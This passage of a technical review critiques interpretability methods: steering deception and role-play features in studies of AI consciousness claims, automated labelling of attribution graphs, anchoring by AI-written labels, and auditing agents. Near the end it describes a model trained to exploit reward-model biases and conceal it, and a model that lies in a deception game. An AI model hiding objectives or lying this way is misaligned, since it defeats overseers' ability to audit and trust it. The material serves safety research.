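4. The claims of consciousness are therefore unlikely to be role-play, and the denials may be.

The first step is an observation, so it holds regardless of how the features are labeled. The second requires the labels to correctly describe what the features do to the output, since the experiment only changes the output. The third and fourth depend on the second. Berg and colleagues reason that if the claims were role-play, turning up role-play features should produce more of those claims. The opposite happened, so they conclude that the denials may be the performance. A simpler possibility is that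 the labels do not predict the effect of steering.

One of the six features is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If that label is literally accurate, turning the feature up should make the model hide that it is a machine. But with deception features turned up, the model's answers included "I am a machine processing language" and "I am executing code". Berg and colleagues could reply that the model was concealing its experience, but that assumes the conclusion the experiment is supposed to support.

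Another possible explanation is that the labels are correct and the features track deception and pretence as topics. Amplifying the features would then bring those topics into the answer, and a model asked about its own consciousness might say that its awareness is fake. Some published answers fit this explanation, including one that refers to "the illusion of awareness" and another that refers to "a fabrication of awareness". If this explanation is right, the model is talking about pretence, and its honesty may not have changed. The published results don't test this.

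### What the TruthfulQA check adds

To get evidence from outside the consciousness question, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features pushed down and 0.20 with them pushed up. Pushing down gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. They suggest that the features may control honesty in general.

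This is the best evidence in the paper for the second step, because it tests what the features do on an unrelated task, and the difference goes in the direction that the labels suggest. The main text gives no score for the unsteered model, though, and the result means different things depending on that score:

| If the unsteered model scored | Then |
|---|---|
| About 0.3 | Pushing down improved the answers and pushing up made them worse |
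| About 0.44 | Pushing down did nothing and pushing up did damage |
| About 0.6 | Both did damage, and pushing up did more |

These unsteered scores are invented, and only the first fits the claim that pushing the features down makes the model more truthful. The main text also has no comparison with random features pushed equally hard. Strong steering made replies worse in AxBench, so a fall to 0.20 could come from general damage. A model can also answer a TruthfulQA question wrongly without lying, by repeating a myth it learned.

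As further controls, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after a prompt about Roman history, after one about consciousness as a concept, and with no prompt. The model never claimed an experience, whether they turned the features up or down. Steering also made little difference to whether the model produced violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages. These results count against the idea that turning the features down simply switches off trained refusals, but they don't test whether the labels are right.

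The first control is also a problem for the fourth step. Berg and colleagues take the near-identical denials that models gave after the three other prompts as a sign that denial may be a trained script. If those denials were role-play, and the features control role-play, suppressing the features should have weakened them. In Llama, the denials persisted. Berg and colleagues can still claim that the features control honesty, but then the denials after the other prompts look honest.

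The paper says its results are not direct evidence of consciousness, and that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. In that case, features for role-play would have no bearing on whether the model's claims of experience are true, even if every label were accurate.

One of Berg and colleagues' six features, "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", has the same label as a feature that DeLeeuw and colleagues steered in the same model without stopping it from lying in their game. The two seem likely to be the same feature. If so, steering it changed what the model said about being conscious but did not stop it from telling a plain lie.

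## How do automated labels enter attribution graphs?

An attribution graph can contain hundreds of features, and readers interpret it through the features' labels. Researchers at Anthropic, who published the method in 2025, wrote most of those labels themselves and grouped the features by hand. Later projects automate this work. One relies entirely on machine-written descriptions and does well on a famous example, but its scores would stay high even if many descriptions were wrong. Two others group the components by behaviour or by influence, so a bad label does less damage, though it can still mislead readers.

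### From a prompt to a pruned graph

The usual example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that answers "Austin" may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may use a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin. An attribution graph is meant to show which of these happened.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the model's state at one layer and can write to every later layer. They put these features in place of the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that do much of the computation in each layer. In an 18-layer test model, the altered version chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a single prompt exactly, they added back whatever the features had failed to reproduce, as "error" terms. They also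 froze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, at its values for that prompt. Each feature's input then becomes a plain sum:

input to feature t = Σ aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Each term aₛ · wₛₜ is the weight of one arrow in the graph. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 10 and a connection of 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature, so the arrow between them has a weight of 3. If the "say Austin" feature's total input is 5, the Texas feature supplies 60% of it. Arrows can also start from the words of the prompt or from error terms, and the final arrows point to the possible answers.

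The full graph is too big to read, so researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the answer. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The amount of pruning is the researchers' choice, and it affects what anyone can find in the graph. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo kept 1,182 features in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2025). Patel, Zhang and Hu used a different set of transcoders, pruned much more heavily and kept 42 in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026).

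### What Anthropic's researchers did by hand

Software built and pruned the graph, and people interpreted it. Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and, for the more abstract ones, the features they connect to. They sometimes started from an automated label, which can bias a person's judgement towards it, but "generally found human labels to be more reliable". They give no count to support that comparison. They also found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal a lot of structure.

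The next manual step was to group features into **supernodes**, sets that an annotator treats as one concept because their features do the same job on a particular prompt. In a graph about the acronym of an invented organisation, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode. They grouped features by their activating texts, by the tokens they promote or by their connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all these cases.

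A feature's library label can differ from the name of its supernode even when both are correct. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues grouped one feature with others for the basketball player even though it activates more strongly on the word "synergy". A supernode's name describes what its features do on one prompt, whereas a library label describes what a feature does across all text. Software that groups features by their library labels will therefore sometimes group them incorrectly, even when every label is correct.

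Finally, the researchers tested the graphs by changing the features in a supernode, usually to the opposite of their original values, and checking whether later supernodes and the answer changed as the arrows predicted. The results mostly agreed with the graphs. The researchers kept attention frozen during these tests too, so any effect that works by changing where the model attends is missing from both the graphs and the tests.

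Fully annotating one graph takes an experienced researcher one to two hours. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed automated grouping of features as an open question. It also described a graph for a reworded Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B. "Texas" features became active, followed by "say Austin" features, as the two-step explanation predicts, but the graph also had paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

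### Where a wrong label does harm

A wrong label can put a feature in the wrong supernode. Suppose a feature responds to cities across the American South, but its label is "Texas" because several of the texts that activate it most strongly mention Houston. If an annotator adds it to the Texas supernode, the arrows to and from that supernode include the feature's influence, and the model seems to depend on the Texas step more than it does. Suppressing the supernode would probably not expose the mistake, because weakening a feature for Southern cities could also make "Austin" less likely.

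A wrong label can also hide a relevant feature. In Birardi and Paulo's example, feature 74108 in layer 20 activates weakly on "is" in the Dallas prompt, and someone who looked only at that prompt would call it a feature for "is". Annotators normally discard features for grammatical words. But on test sentences with different content, the feature was active on "is", "the" and "as", and most strongly just before "capital", so Birardi and Paulo named it "Say (capital)". Even this label may be too narrow, because the feature was also fairly active just before "Austin" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

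A wrong label is hardest to notice when it fits a familiar story. Readers of the Dallas graph know that Dallas is in Texas and expect to find a Texas step in the middle, so they are unlikely to double-check a feature labelled "Texas". They may also dismiss a correctly labelled feature as noise if it doesn't fit the story. For example, one feature in Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph responds to "capital" in the financial sense, as in loans and capital markets, and is presumably active because the prompt contains the word. A diagram that runs only from Dallas to Texas to Austin would also leave out the shortcuts that Lindsey and colleagues found.

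### Giving the whole job to a language model

Patel and colleagues asked for the simplest way to automate the manual steps. For each feature in the pruned graph, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, receives five activating texts from Neuronpedia, the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt under study. It writes a short description. GPT-5 mini then sorts the descriptions in three passes, and each time it also receives the prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens:

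1. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups and leaves out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns them to existing groups where they fit.
3. It merges duplicate groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups unrelated to the prompt.

In the grouping passes, GPT-5 mini works from the descriptions alone. It does not receive the activating texts again, or the arrows, or the layer and token where each feature was active, so Patel and colleagues call the method naive. Grouping costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

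Several of GPT-5 mini's instructions each make a graph easier to read, but together they make an expected "Texas" group more likely to appear and an unexpected group less likely to remain. The model should include a place name in a feature's description if the name recurs in even a minority of the texts, put a borderline feature in a plausible group rather than leave it out, and, in the last pass, drop groups that have no clear link to the prompt's reasoning. Other instructions work against this effect by letting the model use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity and requiring it to take group names from the descriptions.

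To test the method, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country for 97 of them. For two of the other three, a suitable feature was in the graph but the pipeline had not grouped it. For the last, the pruned graph contained no such feature.

Patel and colleagues counted a step as found when a supernode's name matched the state or country, so the figure of 97 depends on the names being right. A useful control would pair the Dallas prompt with feature descriptions from another state's graph and measure how often GPT-5 mini still reports a Texas supernode. Patel and colleagues do not report such a test.

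They tested the supernodes by intervention. Setting an intermediate supernode to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability, both on prompts the model answered correctly and on prompts it got wrong. This is good evidence that the features matter to the answer.

It is weaker evidence that "Texas" is the right label for them. A group of "say Austin" features, or of features for Southern cities, could pass the same test. The suppression half of the test is especially easy to pass: in three of the four subject areas in Birardi and Paulo's experiments, random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled sets did. A stricter test would replace the Texas features with those for California and check whether the model answers "Sacramento".

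### Scores that share a source

Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. For each supernode, language models described every member feature and then summarised those descriptions in one line. A judging model used the summary in two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick which one of ten descriptions belonged to the supernode. In text detection, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated a member of the supernode.

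| Supernodes | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's lead comes almost entirely from feature detection, which is partly circular. Suppose a feature responds to places in Oklahoma, but GPT-5 mini describes it as "Texas places". The grouping step puts it with the other Texas features, and the group is summarized as "Texas". The judge then has to match "Texas" to one of ten descriptions, picks "Texas places", and the pipeline gets a point. The description is wrong throughout, but no stage checks it against the text. The score measures how similar the descriptions in a group are, and the pipeline grouped the features by that similarity.

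People sometimes grouped features by their role on the prompt, so their groups were bound to look less uniform. The wrong answers may also have lowered their score, because Patel and colleagues drew them from ungrouped features. People grouped an average of 34 features per graph, so the ungrouped ones could easily include more Texas features that they hadn't added. The pipeline grouped about 208 features when it sorted a whole graph, and the rest were probably easier to tell apart from the grouped ones. This would explain why the pipeline's score stayed near 82% when it handled up to 200 features and rose to 93% on whole graphs.

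Text detection is less circular because the judge reads real activating texts, so Oklahoma texts would stand out under a "Texas" summary. The pipeline and the people scored about equally on that test. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, so GPT-5 mini was not simply favouring its own wording. Changing the judge doesn't remove the circularity, though, because the new judge reads the same descriptions.

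Patel and colleagues' own arithmetic experiment shows that a high score can mean little. Anthropic's researchers had found that a model adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. In *Circuit Tracing* they suppressed a "last digit is 6" supernode while Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, with the tens digit still correct. They had labelled these features by hand, using plots of each feature's activity over all two-digit additions.

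Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts. A language model judged that 12 of the 1,885 supernodes it named described a step of arithmetic. Most of the rest named digits in the prompt or a number about to appear in the answer, and a few had odd names, such as "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". Yet on 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the mechanism.

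The labels are probably only part of the cause. The pipeline gave its explainer five ordinary web texts per feature, which are a poor guide to what a feature does with sums. Gemma-2-2B may also add numbers less neatly than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's number representations. If that happened here, better labels could not restore it.

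### A thousand graphs, two finds

Because automated annotation is cheap, researchers can look through many graphs without knowing what to look for. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, built a graph for the next word of each, and had GPT-5 mini annotate all the graphs. At about 5 cents per graph, the annotation would cost around $50, while a researcher would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to do it.

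GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated every annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and an unexpected mechanism. The researchers used the ratings to choose 10 graphs, read those themselves and found two interesting:

- **A highway and a river.** The passage said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Supernodes about rivers and streams were active although the passage mentions no water. When the model continued writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".
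- **An Academy Award.** The passage said that *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won the award for Best, and the model predicted "Animated". Separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other films were active together, which suggests that the model was weighing several categories.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the river features reflect planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that these features help the model say "Fork". "North Fork" is a common river name, so such features would often activate in texts about rivers, and an explainer could reasonably label them "rivers". Suppressing the features and reading what the model writes after "Fork" would help distinguish these explanations. Patel and colleagues present the search as a way to generate hypotheses and report no intervention on either graph.

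Rating graphs by how surprising they are tends to favor those with wrong labels. GPT-5.4 received the prompt, the prediction, the supernodes and some feature descriptions, but not the texts behind those descriptions. Its instructions gave high marks for a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and for a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not expect. A wrong label can easily produce both. If GPT-5 mini had described a feature for road signs as "ancient Rome", the highway graph would have contained a surprising hidden concept. People read only the last ten graphs, after two models had processed them. Patel and colleagues do not say why they rejected eight of the ten, so we can't tell how many had looked interesting because of a bad label. We also can't tell how many good graphs were among the 990 that nobody read.

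### Grouping by behaviour

Birardi and Paulo group features without first describing each one in words, as does a system called ADAG, though text still enters at some point.

| Method | What decides the groups | Where text enters |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | The description of each feature | Before grouping |
| Birardi and Paulo | The words on which a feature activates in a few test sentences | A language model chooses the concepts and writes the sentences |
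| ADAG | What activates a neuron and which answers it promotes | After grouping |

In Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting method, a language model picks out the main concepts in the Dallas prompt and writes four or five test sentences about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Software measures every feature on each sentence and applies fixed rules. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the sentences is named after that word. A later-layer feature that nearly always peaks on grammatical words becomes a "Say" feature, named after a content word up to seven tokens away. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can trace a name back to the rule that produced it, which is not possible with a description written by a language model.

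The sentences still limit which names a feature can get. If the language model doesn't generate a concept, no sentence will test for it, and a feature for that concept will get the nearest available name or no group at all. The choice of sentences can therefore favor the familiar explanation. Birardi and Paulo also tuned the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and did not measure how much the groups change with the thresholds.

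For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The version that people annotated on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes. The automated version captures more of the influence from the prompt to the answer (0.53 against 0.30). That measure depends on which features are in the groups and would be the same if someone shuffled the names.

Birardi and Paulo's main test does depend on the names. To swap one state for another, they suppressed the features grouped under the original state, amplified those grouped under the new one, and checked whether the model named the new state's capital. They tried to change the answer to Austin for each of the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states when they amplified the automated groups for Texas, 38 when they amplified the human-made groups, and none when they amplified random features. The difference between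 40 and 38 is too small to favour either kind of group.

Over all 2,450 pairs of states, 72.8% of the swaps worked, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for the most influential features regardless of name. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, at a strength found by searching. With every group included at the default strength, 31.5% of the swaps worked. The random sets had a similar search with three tries instead of seven, which cannot explain such a large gap. Success rates on the other three subjects were 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters.

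A misleading group label may explain one failed intervention. Birardi and Paulo amplified the features grouped under the company behind Oculus, trying to change the model's answer from the founder of Windows' maker to the founder of that company. The model instead began to write about the Oculus Rift, a headset. They think the "company" features really represented the product, so the intervention worked but amplified the wrong concept. They treat this as a hypothesis because they explained the failure only after seeing it.

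### Grouping by attribution

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, worked with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features. For each neuron they computed how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. Two neurons count as similar only if they agree on both:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

Here a is how closely the two neurons' inputs match and c is how closely their effects match, with negative values set to zero. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, c is zero and so is the similarity. Descriptions based only on activating texts could not distinguish those neurons. Software then sorts the neurons into clusters. The researchers choose how many, and they used 64 for the questions about state capitals. The method does not use text labels up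 to this point.

Language models then describe each cluster's inputs and effects, and another model condenses the descriptions into a short name. The clusters are formed before they are named, so the name doesn't affect the result of an experiment on a cluster. On the Dallas question, the model normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster named "Dallas Texas" cut that to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. These results fit both the names and the two-step explanation.

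Arora and colleagues also compared a language model's descriptions with an expert's, on supernodes that people had made for this question. The model's descriptions scored about the same as the expert's on inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and higher on effects (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison favours the model because it wrote 20 descriptions per supernode and kept the one that scored highest on the same test.

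The short names are less reliable than the clusters. The paper's appendix lists the names twice, and what appears to be the same cluster is "Huntington state names" in one list and "West North" in the other. Another cluster, "Iowa Cedar Rapids", has a confused description that mentions "Rapids" in relation to New York City. One of the cluster's effects is to make the city in the question less likely as an answer, which a reader would probably not guess from the name.

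Patel and colleagues also tried their method on neurons, using graphs built with ADAG's code. The method grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features, and for a question about Burlington it produced no supernode for Vermont. Descriptions written from activating texts seem to work poorly for neurons, which usually respond to several unrelated things. ADAG avoids part of this problem by describing what a cluster does on the prompts under study.

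In their last experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. When they switched off a cluster of 51 neurons named "urgent medication reminders", harmful replies fell from 28% to 0%. The cluster acts at the last token before the reply, and they think it is responsible for following instructions in general. Someone who knew only the name and the drop in harmful replies might conclude instead that talk of urgent medication triggers the bad advice.

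## Does seeing the automated label first change a human's judgement?

Seeing the automated label first probably does change a human's judgement, but the direct evidence on feature labels comes from three people in one case study. One of them read the automated phrases before the example texts and later reversed three judgements. Controlled experiments on other tasks, with hundreds or thousands of participants, found that AI suggestions can change people's answers substantially. The case study also found that quality dropped sharply when a classifier extended the experts' judgements to features they had not inspected.

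### How the three experts worked

Ameisen and colleagues remarked that an automated label can bias a person who starts from it, but they did not measure the effect. *DECODE* comes closer to measuring it. The paper presents a tool for checking automated labels and reports how three interpretability researchers, P1, P2 and P3, used it on an SAE with 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They had one to three years of experience in the field, and each spent about two hours on the task.

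For each feature, the tool has 20 activating texts, five from each quarter of the activation range, and three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and displays one phrase for each group. The shading behind the phrase shows how far the explainers agree:

group score = (m − 1) / 2 × (sum of phrase weights)

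Here m is the number of explainers that contributed to the group. Each phrase has a weight of 1 divided by the number of phrases in its label, so longer labels don't count for more. A phrase that only one explainer wrote scores zero. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, because explainers can share a bias, as the developers acknowledge.

The experts worked in three stages:

1. They compared pairs of similar features and marked those that divide one concept arbitrarily ("incoherent splitting").
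2. They decided whether the labels of each remaining feature fit its texts ("well explained") or not ("need revision").
3. For features that needed revision, they decided whether the labels missed a pattern in the wording ("missed syntax"), missed a pattern in topic or tone ("missed context"), or had no clear pattern to describe ("noisy activation"). They could also change the verdict to "well explained".

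Reading texts side by side revealed faults that scoring each label separately would miss. Feature 13143 activates on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 activates on "state". Both labels were accurate, but the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", so P1 marked the pair as incoherent splitting.

### Three reversed judgements

In stage 2, the screen shows the texts above the automated phrases so that the expert can look for a pattern before reading the phrases, but nothing enforces that order. P1 and P3 formed a hypothesis from the texts first, while P2 read the phrases first.

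For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". P2 searched the texts for that pattern, found few matches, and marked the feature as needing revision. On a closer reading in stage 3, P2 found the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained". P2 reversed the verdicts on features 15101 and 5026 in the same way. The developers attribute all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives.

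P2 rejected good labels, apparently by taking a phrase too literally, whereas the usual worry about anchoring is that a person will accept a wrong label. The study could easily have missed cases where P2 wrongly accepted a label in stage 2, because only features marked as needing revision got a second look in stage 3.

Reading the texts first did not remove the machine's influence either. P1 could find no concept in the texts for feature 582, so P1 borrowed "careful examination of records" from the phrases. P1 then checked it against the texts, found several mismatches and marked the feature as needing revision. All three experts had also seen automated labels in stage 1, where the tool displays the best-scoring label above each feature's texts.

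With only three participants, we can tell that a trained researcher can make this kind of mistake, but not how often it happens. P2 chose to read the phrases first, so we cannot separate the effect of the order from P2's other habits. Nobody judged the same features without labels. P2 spent an average of 45 seconds on each feature in stage 2 and might have overlooked "citation omitted" at that speed anyway.

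### Controlled experiments on other tasks

The largest effect comes from a task with several defensible answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19, using a list of 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, some unaided and others with GPT-4's suggested tags. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

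The suggestions also changed the findings. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts in the unaided group and 19 in one of the assisted groups. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unaided majority and 0.79 against the majority that had seen its suggestions. A study that validates feature labels by showing them to people and asking for corrections could inflate its results in the same way. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence and did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

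That experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so the suggestions may have improved some tags. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. They gave 2,784 people tables of company emissions, each with a figure described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts.

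People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to later answers. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, including fewer correct ones. Every participant saw suggestions, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the 69% miss rate on conceptual errors came from the suggestions and how much from the difficulty of the task.

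A study of online shopping tests the effect of order more directly. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. Half saw the summary first. The summary moved people's opinion of a product towards the summary's assessment by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.39 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could shift an opinion that people had already formed from the summary.

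Participants noticed only part of this influence. In about 28% of all judgements, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5%. People who distrusted the summaries were still influenced by them.

Experts can be influenced too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists making numerical estimates gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. On average, they therefore moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. This figure is not an error rate, because moving towards good advice is sensible.

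One small test found little effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 texts and agreed with the model 70–80% of the time. When they labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. Two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and sentiment is often easier to identify than what a feature's activating texts have in common.

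### How far these results apply to feature labels

The direction of the effect probably carries over to feature labelling, but the sizes may not. As in the tagging task, several descriptions can seem to fit. As with the hardest errors in the emissions task, a plausible label can be wrong for a reason the reader must work out. One example is Delphi's label naming "on" for a feature that responds to television nouns. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists, whom they did not test, might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers.

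The shopping experiment is the closest match for a feature library, where the label sits above the example texts. However, its reviews were clearly positive or negative, which made a misleading summary easy to spot. A feature's texts are rarely so clear, so reading them may do less to correct a first impression from the label. But an interpretability researcher who knows labels are often wrong may read the texts more critically than a shopper reads reviews.

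*DECODE* recommends that tools make people read the evidence before the label. The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this, since the same summary had less than half the influence when it came second. Reading the evidence first would not remove the influence entirely. The pathologists formed their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and still moved halfway towards the AI's.

### What happened to the features nobody read

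The three experts gave 279 final verdicts by hand on 233 features. A classifier trained on each expert's judgements, with some automatic cut-offs, then assigned a verdict to every other feature. The table shows the results for all 16,384 features.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdicts by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | 43% | 45% | 46% |
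| Missed syntax (features) | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context (features) | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting (features) | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Macro-F1, hand verdicts | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1, extended verdicts | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The experts' totals for the two largest categories are similar, but they didn't necessarily put the same features in each. On features that more than one of them had judged, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts imply that the pairs of experts had judged only 16, 18 and 25 features in common. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated "well explained" from "noisy activation". A few judgements had a large effect on the rarer categories. For example, P1's 731 "missed context" features are based on two judgements made by hand.

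The tool's design may also have shaped the totals. In stage 2, it automatically marks features with low label scores as needing revision, and its developers set the default cut-off partly to balance the two verdicts. In stage 3, the classifier must choose among three kinds of failure, whereas the experts could also return a feature to "well explained" and apparently often did. Unless the published totals include features marked "unsure", they imply that P1 did this for 13 of the 34 features inspected in stage 3, P2 for 23 of 52 and P3 for 30 of 61. The true share of noisy features may therefore be well below 43–46%. Some features counted as noisy may also be output-centric, a category the tool lacks.

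Macro-F1 measures how well the verdicts match a reference set. Each category gets an F1 score, which weights false alarms and misses equally, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the five scores. A rare category therefore counts as much as a common one. A method that scored 0.8 on three common categories and 0 on two rare ones would get 0.48. This matters here because only 16 of the 233 reference features belong to "missed syntax" and 11 to "missed context".

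A plausible cause of the fall from 0.60–0.65 to 0.23–0.29 is that the classifier had to reproduce the experts' judgements from evidence they had barely used. In stages 2 and 3, it received 11 numbers per feature, which summarised the label scores, the agreement between explainers, and the activations, but it did not see the texts. P1 disregarded the label scores, P3 said they had little influence, and P2 consulted them without ever changing a verdict.

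With hand and extended verdicts combined, each expert's session scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 from applying fixed cut-offs to the scores without human judgement. The two approaches made different mistakes. The fixed cut-offs recognised only 10% of noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts' sessions recognised 67–87%. Pooling all three sessions raised the score to 0.62. But the reference set contains only features that at least one expert had judged by hand, so the pooled result includes no extended verdicts and doesn't show how pooling performs on the other 16,151 features.

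The reference set has its own anchoring problem. One of the developers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled its features separately, without seeing the experts' verdicts, but the developer then read the model's reasons before settling each final label. The reference labels may therefore lean towards Claude's, and the developers describe them as one author's interpretation of the categories, not as independent ground truth. The features are also harder than average, because the tool directs experts to ambiguous cases. The classifier probably does better than 0.23–0.29 on ordinary features, but measuring how much better would require a hand-labelled random sample. P1 suggested a similar check, in which the tool would show experts a random sample of the classifier's confident verdicts.

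## Do auditing agents treat feature labels as evidence?

Auditing agents change their conclusions after reading feature labels, but the labels rarely make those conclusions more accurate. In a 2026 test with 1,294 questions, an agent with labels and an agent without them disagreed on about one question in ten, and the agent without labels was right in most of those cases. When agents searched a model for a hidden behaviour, labels helped with a few targets and made little difference overall. No published experiment appears to have given an agent deliberately wrong labels, so we don't know how much a wrong label can mislead it.

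### What the agent receives

An auditing agent repeatedly writes a message or calls a tool, receives text in return, and decides what to do next. A feature label appears as one line of that text.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave its auditing agent a tool for reading SAE feature labels. The tool ran the model under investigation on 50 fixed prompts and, at each token, took the 50 most active features of a Goodfire SAE, along with Goodfire's labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features that looked low-level or grammatical, then scored each token by how well its remaining features fitted a common theme. The agent could read the results for tokens that scored at least 0.4. It could not use this tool to look up the texts that activate a feature or to steer the feature.

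A wrong label that fits the theme would pass both filters. The filters can also remove useful features. When DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the same Llama model in their Secret Hitler game, the feature that produced guilty admissions had a label about articles and linking words. The first filter would probably have discarded it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave their agent more choice. It chose up to 32 tokens per call and received the 15 most active features at each, with their Neuronpedia labels. With five calls, it could read up to 2,400 labels before answering one question, without seeing any of the texts the labels were based on.

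### The hidden-objective game

The best-known auditing test is a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers built a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of people to find it.

The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor wins by discovering that the target knowingly exploits the errors of reward models. Three of the four human teams succeeded.

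People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the game to language models that could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

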